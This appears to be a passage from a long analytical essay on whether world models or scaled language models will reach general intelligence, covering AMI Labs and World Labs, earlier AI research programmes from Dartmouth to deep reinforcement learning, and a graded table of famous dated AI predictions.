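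These results are strong evidence against the claim that language-based systems cannot learn an environment's rules. Memorised facts about games would not tell Astra what a key does in a game it has never seen. It had to form expectations from a few trials and use them to choose a series of moves, which is the ability LeCun thinks such systems lack. Astra may have an implicit world model, or it may write out hypotheses and test them one by one. The difference matters little for the route claim, because nobody had to build a separate JEPA in either case. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games between March and September, but even then the systems learned a general exploration skill that transferred to new rules.

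Grid games do not test physical skill. A grid has a limited number of squares and colours, so a model can describe it exactly in text. The game does not change while the agent plans, and the same key press has the same effect under the same conditions. A robot that pushes a cup has to deal with friction it cannot see, a camera that shows only one side, and an arm that never moves exactly as commanded. A language model could get every rule of a grid game right and still knock over the cup when controlling a robot. However, V-JEPA 2-AC also needs its surroundings to stay still while it plans, because it takes 16 seconds to plan a movement, which is too slow to respond to a falling cup.

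### Robots in homes and cars on roads

Household robots remain far less capable than people. In tests by Zholus and colleagues, the best system for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere succeeded about half the time, without training for the particular tasks. Such training raises success rates, but even a robot that succeeded 95% of the time would clear ten objects from a table without a mistake in only about 60% of attempts. It could often pick up an object it had dropped, but a dropped glass might break. When the company 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

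Self-driving has come further. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars predict how other road users will move before choosing a path, so they contain an explicit predictive model, but only of traffic. They also use detailed maps and vast amounts of driving data. No machine yet learns to drive as quickly as LeCun's teenager, who needs 20 hours.

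Generated worlds arrived too late to explain this success. Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026, according to The Free Press Journal, years after its first driverless rides. It uses Genie 3 to build a specialised simulation model, which lets engineers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. The carmaker Rivian has bought the company Third Dimension for the same purpose, The Indian Express reports. World models are thus becoming tools for testing driving systems that already work, while no approach yet works reliably in the home.

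### AMI Labs and World Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and set up AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. By August it had published theoretical papers on JEPAs but no trained models or demonstrations. Nabla, a health technology company, has an exclusive partnership to build medical AI on AMI's models.

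The company's statements about its schedule differ. At the launch LeCun said AMI would release its first models "quickly", but he has also indicated that there may be no product for about five years. In July he told the BBC the company would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, calls world models complementary to LLMs, a more modest position than LeCun's advice to abandon language models.

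FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has turned these uncertainties into three predictions:

- AMI's first public product, model or programming interface will most likely come around May 2028, with an 80% chance that the date falls between March 2027 and January 2031.
- There is a 15% chance that a world model will beat frontier LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028.
- AMI's reported valuation at the end of 2027 will be about $4.5 billion, with an 80% chance that it lies between $4.4 billion and $18.5 billion.

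The second forecast is a weaker test of the technology than it seems. It comes true only if AMI itself releases a system and compares it with language models on a test that others recognise. A company that works privately with industrial partners might have an excellent model and never meet these conditions. The forecast will get a Brier score of 0.72 if such a result appears in time and 0.02 if it does not. The valuation forecast equals the present figure because FutureSearch sees about an even chance that AMI will raise no further money by then. The forecaster also admits to believing in LLMs and to having ranked AMI last among comparable start-ups on every measure.

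Fei-Fei Li's World Labs has taken a more commercial path. It had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*, and already sells Marble. On 1 September, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presented a larger model that can reconstruct real places from a few pictures for use in robot simulations. Access was at first by request, but a headline in DeepLearning.AI's November newsletter, *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, announces the model's release to developers.

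On 28 September World Labs (2026) said that it had agreed to join the chip maker AMD. The price was $8.2 billion in shares. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that the sale is complete and that Fei-Fei Li is now AMD's chief scientist. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) adds that the deal closed on 13 November, when the nearly 15 million new shares were worth about $8.0 billion. AMD expects the work to help it plan future chips, and its rival NVIDIA already offers its own world models. The price therefore reflects competition between chip makers as well as confidence in the research, and it is weak evidence about whether such models lead to AGI.

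Outsiders can check very little of what these companies claim. Wang and colleagues had to leave Genie 2 and Genie 3 out of their statistics because DeepMind had described them only in technical reports and blog posts. Zholus and colleagues note that few technical details are public about the later driving models of the British company Wayve. Viewers of a demonstration video cannot tell how many attempts failed, how closely the scene resembled the training data or how much the system cost to train. Testing the route claim would require the training costs for both sides, to compare what each approach achieves for the same money. Other laboratories can repeat the RoboJEPA experiments because Meta released the models and code. But OpenAI has not released Astra's weights, so nobody outside the company can probe its network for a model of the games it plays, as researchers did with the Othello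 network.

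## Earlier research programmes that were expected to reach general intelligence

Nobody can yet compare explicit world models with language models that use the same amount of compute. But since the 1950s researchers have claimed that other approaches would lead to general intelligence, and critics have said that several of them had no future. How those predictions turned out gives some indication of how far to trust the current ones.

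### Dartmouth and the symbol system hypothesis

In August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying what they named artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. For that summer, they promised only a significant advance on at least one of these problems.

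The organisers had grounds for their confidence. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that they had often reduced complicated problems to simple models and then built working machines from those models. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do, and there was little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

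The proposal also claimed that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not of machine capacity. The IBM 701, which one of the four had designed, had a memory of 73,728 bits. The 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, would fill the memories of about 38 million such computers at 16 bits each. Better programs mattered too, but nobody got a machine to use language well without an enormous increase in capacity. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks in the proposal. That is no longer true of language, though the engineers who succeeded described a way for a machine to learn the rules of language from text instead of describing the rules themselves.

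The Dartmouth group included neural networks in its plans, but most AI researchers of the following decades worked with symbols. Newell and Simon stated the assumption behind this work as the physical symbol system hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). A physical symbol system stores patterns, such as ON(CUP, TABLE), and has processes that create, change and destroy them. A pattern designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to act in a way that depends on the object. The hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Newell and Simon meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can reach general intelligence if someone organises it in the right way.

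Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis makes the same claims of necessity and sufficiency for symbols that are now made for world models. They called the hypothesis empirical and accepted that it might be false, but half a century later it is still hard to say whether it is. They noted that their definition of a symbol system closely fits general-purpose computers, and language models run on such computers, so a defender can count language models as confirmation. Yet a language model's knowledge lies in connection strengths that nobody wrote down as expressions, which is hardly what researchers in the symbolic programme had in mind. Whether world models are necessary for general intelligence likewise depends on how "world model" is defined.

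Symbolic AI produced planning and search methods, theorem provers and programming languages. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional Go player in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

### Dreyfus, Shannon and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the symbolic programme in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He observed that early success in the field was followed by lofty claims and then by unexpected difficulties. He argued that people use context to understand ambiguous sentences and unconscious processes to recognise objects, and that the programs of the time could do neither. Armstrong and colleagues think he was often right, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, agrees and adds that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and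 often misrepresented him when they did.

Muehlhauser disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about how much Dreyfus ruled out. Armstrong and colleagues read him as saying that digital computers were near their limits and that progress would require a different kind of machine. Later chess and translation programs refuted that claim. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" sloppily, to mean a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. On this reading his criticism holds up well, because the programs that eventually coped with ambiguity learned from examples instead of following handwritten rules. Even so, a funder who read Dreyfus's report in 1965 would not have learned that the same type of machine could succeed if programmed differently.

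Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth organisers, was more careful. Muehlhauser quotes him suggesting in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a computer in which no single component has an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. But in 1963 Shannon also correctly predicted that brain-like networks would produce no spectacular results for a decade or two unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough.

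In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill assessed artificial intelligence research for Britain's Science Research Council. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but very little in the general-purpose robots meant to connect them. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, it must consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and 10¹⁵ to look fifteen steps ahead, so a method that works on a toy problem may be hopeless on a real one. Lighthill was right about unguided search, but his argument did not justify ruling out programs that learn which moves are worth examining. AlphaGo later avoided the explosion this way.

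According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government used the report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities, and restored the funding in the 1980s. AI research suffered less elsewhere. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for the field.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, put his hopes in networks of artificial neurons. Rosenblatt (1958) announced the perceptron, a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". In the simplest version, points on an artificial retina connect at random to association units, which send signals to a response unit. When the machine responds to a picture, the units that contributed to the response grow stronger, so a similar picture tends to produce the same response.

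Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, should recognise a shape it had seen before 92% of the time and a new one 85% of the time. With endless training, both figures would approach 88.7%. He also reported a proof that if the strengths gradually decayed, the machine would sort any environment into classes without a teacher. He imagined automatic translators and pilots in the more distant future, but he expected no practical applications soon and did not know whether the next stage would take two years or ten.

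Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, and Seymour Papert set out to show what perceptrons could not do. In the introduction to their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky (1969) and Papert complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "serial" so loosely that the machines they described belonged to mythology. Their own results were exact. Suppose a perceptron sees two pixels, each on or off, and should fire only if an odd number of them is on. It gives the pixels weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the weights of those that are on, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. This requires

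- with no pixel on: 0 ≤ *θ*;
- with one pixel on: *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*;
- with both pixels on: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

The second line implies that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *θ*, which contradicts the third line. Adding a third input that is on only when both pixels are, with a weight of −2, solves the problem. But to tell whether the number of lit pixels in a whole picture is odd or even, at least one input unit would have to take input from every pixel. The online notes *Minsky & Papert’s “Perceptrons”* (2017) point out that a perceptron with enough input units can make any classification, so the limits come from restricting which pixels each unit can take input from.

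Networks with several layers of adjustable connections can escape these limits. Minsky and Papert had no theorem against such networks, only what they called "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was certainly a bad one, but it did less harm than the popular story suggests. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found that researchers already knew they needed more layers and had failed to find a good way to train them. By the time the book came out, one leading group had moved on to engineering applications and another to symbolic robotics. Minsky and Papert's arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s and added to the crisis. In a later article, Olazaran attributes the official view, that the book had proved the whole approach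 hopeless, to symbolic AI researchers' need to justify their field's dominance.

The missing training method was back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. Paul Werbos developed a version in the 1970s but met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Interest surged, but Bottou (2017) writes in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)* that neural network research then "died again" and reappeared two decades later as deep learning.

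In the years before 2012, most machine-learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and to analyse mathematically. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were among the few who kept working on neural networks. In 2012, a neural network won an image-recognition contest and changed the minds of researchers in the field. It had the same basic design as the networks LeCun had trained in 1989. It used some new training tricks, but the largest differences were over a million labelled pictures and far faster processors. The people who dismissed neural networks in 2005 were right that the results were poor, but wrong to assume that the method was the cause.

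### Expert systems, Cyc and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems were programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which engineers wrote by interviewing specialists. R1, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank as customers found the systems expensive to maintain and unreliable in cases the rules did not cover.

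Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs. Researchers tried to dampen it, and they introduced the phrase "AI winter" as a warning in a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of the boom. It would therefore be unfair to count the boom as a broken promise of general intelligence.

Douglas Lenat aimed at general intelligence. He thought expert systems failed because they lacked common sense, so a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles. In 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, a consortium that American firms had formed in response to Japanese competition. He planned for his staff to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to read books and learn the rest on its own. They entered more than 20 million statements and rules over the following decades, and businesses bought some applications,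 but Cyc never began to learn on its own. The historian Thomas Haigh judges in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM) that Cyc served mostly to show the limitations of symbolic AI.

Like LeCun, Lenat thought that existing systems lacked the ordinary knowledge that everyone has and few people write down. Cyc was in part an attempt to write by hand what LeCun wants a JEPA to learn from video. Lenat was probably right about what was missing, but Cyc still failed. LeCun can reply that learning has succeeded in many places where handwritten rules did not. That is a good reason to expect more from his method than from Cyc, but it applies equally to language models.

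Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The trade ministry funded machines that would use many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions quickly, and it hoped these machines would converse, translate and give expert advice. The engineers built fast parallel machines for logic programs. However, ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones, and fast deduction did not give a computer the knowledge to hold a conversation. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

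### Robots without models, and learning from reward

Rodney Brooks told roboticists to use the world as its own model, and he based part of his argument on evolution. It took billions of years to get from single cells to insects and a few hundred million more to get to humans, who have had writing and expert knowledge for only a few thousand years. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part, and that language and reasoning should be fairly simple for a creature that can already do both. His laboratory built robots controlled by layers of simple reactions. One of them, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs. In 1993 he began work on Cog, a humanoid that was meant to develop human-like abilities by interacting with people. When Cog went to a museum about ten years later, its abilities were still far below those of a small child.

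The useful result was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner introduced in 2002 by iRobot, a company that Brooks co-founded. It moved around the room by simple rules, without a map, and sold in the millions. From 2015 iRobot also sold versions that mapped the home as they cleaned. This model of the world did help, though only with vacuuming, because a robot that keeps track of where it has been wastes less time.

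Brooks's claim that moving and sensing are harder than they look has held up well, as household robots still drop objects such as cups. But language models now write essays and programs without ever having moved, which counts against his claim that reasoning must be built on top of moving and sensing, unless one denies that language models reason.

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, was the next programme expected to reach general intelligence. DeepMind's programs learned Atari games from the screen and the score, then mastered Go and chess. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats needs to see nuts, remember where it buried them and predict what other squirrels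 will do. Likewise, the paper argued, an agent in a rich enough environment would acquire perception, memory and planning because each brings more reward. The paper did not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn them.

Reinforcement learning was slow. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 45,000 years before it beat the world champions in 2019. Games make this possible because they provide an automatic score and allow endless practice, but few other tasks offer either. Reinforcement learning became important again when developers applied it to language models, at first to make their answers more helpful and from 2024 to improve their reasoning. A network that had already learned to predict text needed far less trial and error to find good answers. Reward may still be sufficient in principle, as the four researchers argued, but learning from reward alone has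 so far been slower than combining reward with prediction.

### Scaling up language models

The case for scaling rests on measurements such as those of Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. When developers use computing power as efficiently as possible, the error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the number of operations, so a tenfold increase in *C* cuts the error by about 11%. Advocates of scaling also assume that lower error brings more general abilities. No formula guarantees this, but they point out that larger models have repeatedly passed tests that smaller ones failed.

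Haigh thought these successes reflected familiar test questions. He tried ChatGPT on the well-known Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then wrote six versions of the puzzle, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped, for example by having the host reveal the car. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six.

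This was good evidence about the model he tested but weaker evidence against the approach, because GPT-6 Astra has since learned the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But Astra does not show that Kaplan's kind of scaling was enough, since its developers did more than train it to predict text. If such a system reaches AGI, both the advocates of scaling and the people who called for something more will be able to claim they were right.

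### What this suggests about world models

Several of these programmes produced something valuable, such as symbolic search and R1, without reaching general intelligence. World models may well do the same. They already help engineers test driving systems, and would still do so if they did not lead to AGI. Commercial success is therefore poor evidence that a line of research leads to AGI.

The critics were more reliable about the limits of a particular technique than about what might grow out of it. Minsky and Papert's theorem still stands, and so does Lighthill's point about unguided search. LeCun's case against language models contains both kinds of claim. His complaint that text omits much physical knowledge is a testable criticism of one kind of training. His advice to stop working on language models assumes that no extension of them will overcome the problem. Minsky and Papert made a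 similar judgement about neural networks and were wrong.

Researchers dropped world models and took them up again when more data and faster computers made learned models practical. This history is a reason not to dismiss LeCun's programme for its lack of results so far. It is a weaker reason to expect success, because people are more likely to remember the dismissed ideas that came back than the ones that did not. For example, Olazaran mentions a great variety of other approaches that grew out of cybernetics, and few people outside the history of science could name any of them.

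Researchers also tended to combine the approaches they revived. AlphaGo used neural networks, reinforcement learning and search, whose supporters had often regarded each other as rivals. Language models now write and run symbolic programs, and Genie 4 depends on a language model to plan its scenes. If this continues, it may not be clear which approach led to AGI.

This record does not give a reliable probability that the next attempt will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. Counting symbolic AI, the perceptron of the 1960s, expert systems, Cyc, the Fifth Generation, Brooks's robots and deep reinforcement learning as seven failures gives 11%. But symbolic AI, Cyc and the Fifth Generation shared methods and assumptions, expert systems mostly did not aim at AGI, and language models use ideas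 from both the perceptron and deep reinforcement learning. If for these reasons we count only symbolic AI and Brooks's robots, the rule gives 25%. The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally promising. These attempts influenced one another and involved some of the same people. Minsky, for example, took part in the Dartmouth workshop and also argued against the perceptron, and the rise of symbolic AI helped cause the decline of neural networks.

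Until AGI arrives, any count of the programmes that failed to reach it will also include those that are still on the way to it. In 2005, for example, a historian could have listed neural networks as a failure because the field had already declined twice.

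## Famous dated predictions and how they turned out

If a prediction names an achievement and a date, people can grade it without agreeing on what counts as AGI. But several of the famous predictions in this table are harder to grade than they look.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
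| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 | Not met |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI is "substantially solved" | A generation, so about 1997 | Not met |
| Coulom | 2014 | A program beats top Go players on equal terms | About 2024 | AlphaGo did so in 2016 |
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning outdoes radiologists | 2021, possibly 2026 | Met for some image reading, not for the job |
| Ford | 2016 | A fully autonomous car is in commercial service | 2021 | Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
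| Musk | 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis are on the road | 2020 | A small service began in 2025 |
| LeCun | 2022 | Text never teaches a model that objects move with their table | None | Wrong within about a year |
| Marcus | 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Depends on what the wall is |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Depends on whose code counts |

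### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon announced four predictions at a dinner for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The talk was joint work with Allen Newell, published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. By then, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

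Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a warning that successful programs of this kind were still very few. One proved theorems, another told the letter A from O, and a computer in Illinois composed counterpoint. Simon and Newell also said, without giving a date, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", a far bolder claim than the other four.

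Chess took 40 years instead of the predicted ten. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the first program to play credible chess examined 1,100 positions per second in 1962, and Deep Blue examined 200 million when it beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. In a mailing-list debate that October, Crocker (1997) objected that Deep Blue still wasn't world champion, because IBM had tuned it to beat Kasparov and it would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds. The prediction's wording supports his objection, but he expected a computer to become champion within a few more years.

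Simon and Newell had also expected computers to play chess by heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out a few promising moves. The Los Angeles Times (2005) called this part of the forecast entirely wrong. Simon had disagreed in the half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that he wrote with Toshinori Munakata. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and its speed only doubled in the following year. Doubling the speed of a program that considers four or five replies at each turn lets it look about half a turn further ahead. Yet grandmasters saw a marked change in its play, so Simon and Munakata gave most of the credit to better chess knowledge. This may explain the improvement, but not the level of play. By their own figures, people search at most about 1,000 branches before a move, while Deep Blue examined some 18 billion positions. In the other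 half of the article, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admits that he had expected Kasparov to win easily, so at least one expert was still underestimating computers in 1997.

As far as anyone can judge, the other three predictions had also failed by 1967. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, suggested that the closest match to the predicted theorem was the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996. But a mathematician had posed that question, and Simon and Newell expected the computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it. The music prediction is hard to judge because they never said how many critics had to like the music.

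In a 1998 email, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He can only have meant that they had the direction of progress right, since the deadline had passed three decades earlier.

### Any work, within a generation

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates this to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980, though writers often date it to a 1965 book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the passage goes on to discuss comparative advantage. Under this economic principle, machines take the jobs where their lead over people is greatest, and people keep the rest even if machines could do those too. Simon expected people to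 keep manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services.

That context softens his forecast about employment but not his technical one, because he said that "technologically" machines would be able to do all of it, and by 1980 they could not. His list of what people would keep has proved much more accurate, as the poor performance of household robots shows.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction had failed by 1997 at the latest. In 1961 he had said more cautiously that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so.

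The mathematician I. J. Good gave margins of error, which was unusual. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, or between about 1972 and 1989, provided that it came within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the most difficult scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, and the ranges he gave ended in 1989 and 2004 without the machines he had predicted.

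### The quotation Minsky disputed

The most extreme early forecast appeared in Life magazine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

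Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI that report Minsky's written protest, and in a 1997 book Minsky called the quotation "made up". The article is unreliable in other ways. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described watching the robot search the rooms along a corridor for a block, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said the team was changing computers during the visit and demonstrated nothing.

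Another passage in the article fits badly with the quotation. Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to get the machine to recognize that Mary had not eaten her little lamb for lunch. Someone struggling with that would have had little reason to expect a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978.

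Minsky did say provocative things, however. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls a former associate's advice to use one of Minsky's outrageous remarks only if he repeated it three times. Minsky later said that around 1970 he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's remark back only to 1977, after the early optimism had failed. Nobody has produced a recording or Minsky's letter of protest, so his forecast should be taken from his signed statement of 1967, which is also optimistic, rather than from the quotation.

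### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. People who quote him often leave out the ten-year figure.

Software has since become very good at parts of the work. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, first reported in 2023, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and radiologists using it found at least as many cancers. But radiologists also consult other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and the demand for scans has grown. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.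 Read that way, his prediction was partly right, but his advice to stop training radiologists would make sense only if software could do the whole job. Hospitals that followed it would now be short of staff.

Predictions about driverless cars had firmer dates. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a "fully autonomous" car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service in 2021. The next month John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and private car ownership is still common in major American cities.

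Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a collection of 44 failed forecasts, includes six by Elon Musk. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would "next year for sure" have "over a million robotaxis on the road". He qualified this by saying he expected regulators to approve the service in some places but not everywhere. He was counting customers' cars, which a software update would turn into taxis. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, but the software was not ready. Its taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat.

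Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, so a prediction that a few such taxis would exist by 2021 would have been right. Ford and Musk were wrong about whose cars they would be, how many there would be and where they would run.

### Go, a moved table and a wall

Predictions about Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, erred in the other direction by underestimating computers. In March 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. When Wired asked Coulom how long it would take a machine to win without a handicap, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, although Lee had expected to lose one game at most.

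In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the design of Deep Blue, correctly predicted that a Go machine would reach world-champion strength within ten years. But he expected it to win by the kind of exhaustive search that Deep Blue used, and he doubted the random sampling of games that AlphaGo later combined with neural networks. His forecast was a success if judged only by its date, although a laboratory that had followed his advice would probably have failed.

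In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun claimed that no language model could learn that an object on a table moves with the table. He said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," and joked that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. The ChatGPT-generation chatbots that OpenAI released from that November answered the question correctly. They probably did not copy the answer from the interview, because their training text came almost entirely from 2021 and earlier.

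LeCun had claimed that the information was missing from text, but a model trained on text gave the correct answer. This refutes his example, even if answering correctly is not the same as understanding. It does not refute his general view of what text leaves out. He deserves some credit for choosing an example that anyone could test.

Marcus's claim is much harder to grade. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, set no deadline. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E 2 a month later and released ChatGPT before the end of the year, and many people mocked the title. Marcus replied that he had never denied there would be progress. He said the wall consisted of particular problems, such as unreliability and false statements, that larger models had not solved.

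For cases like this, Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, and warn against weakening claims one likes or exaggerating those one dislikes. If Marcus's title means that deep learning would stop improving, it was badly wrong. If it means that making models larger would not by itself make them truthful, he was largely right, since current models still invent facts and developers have added other kinds of training and tools. The essay supports the second reading better than the title does, but a title that can still be read as correct after so much unexpected progress is not very useful as a forecast.

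### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline was 10 September 2025. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, so his prediction could come true even if companies still employed many programmers.

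Keenable counts the forecast as a miss because later estimates at major companies were around 25 to 30%. But executives at Google and Microsoft gave similar figures in April 2025, only a month after Amodei spoke, so a figure from after the deadline is fairer to him. In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, said coding agents wrote about half of its code, still well short of 90%.

In October 2025 Amodei said his 90% prediction had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Forecasters are not the best judges of their own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to grade those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that the predictions had turned out surprisingly well but that Kurzweil's own grades were very inaccurate. Anthropic's later figures also cast doubt on Amodei's claim. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over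 80% of the company's merged code (code that programmers have accepted into the product) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Unless the share fell after October, Amodei's 90% must have referred to something other than merged code.

The AI share of code can vary greatly depending on which code he counted. Suppose a programmer adds 200 lines to a product in a week, half of them written by AI, and also has the AI write 800 lines of test scripts that she later throws away. AI wrote 900 of the 1,000 lines, or 90%, but only 50% of the code added to the product. In 2024 researchers at Google reported that accepted AI suggestions supplied half of the characters in code, excluding anything that engineers had copied and pasted. A few months later Google's chief executive put the AI share of new code at just over a quarter.

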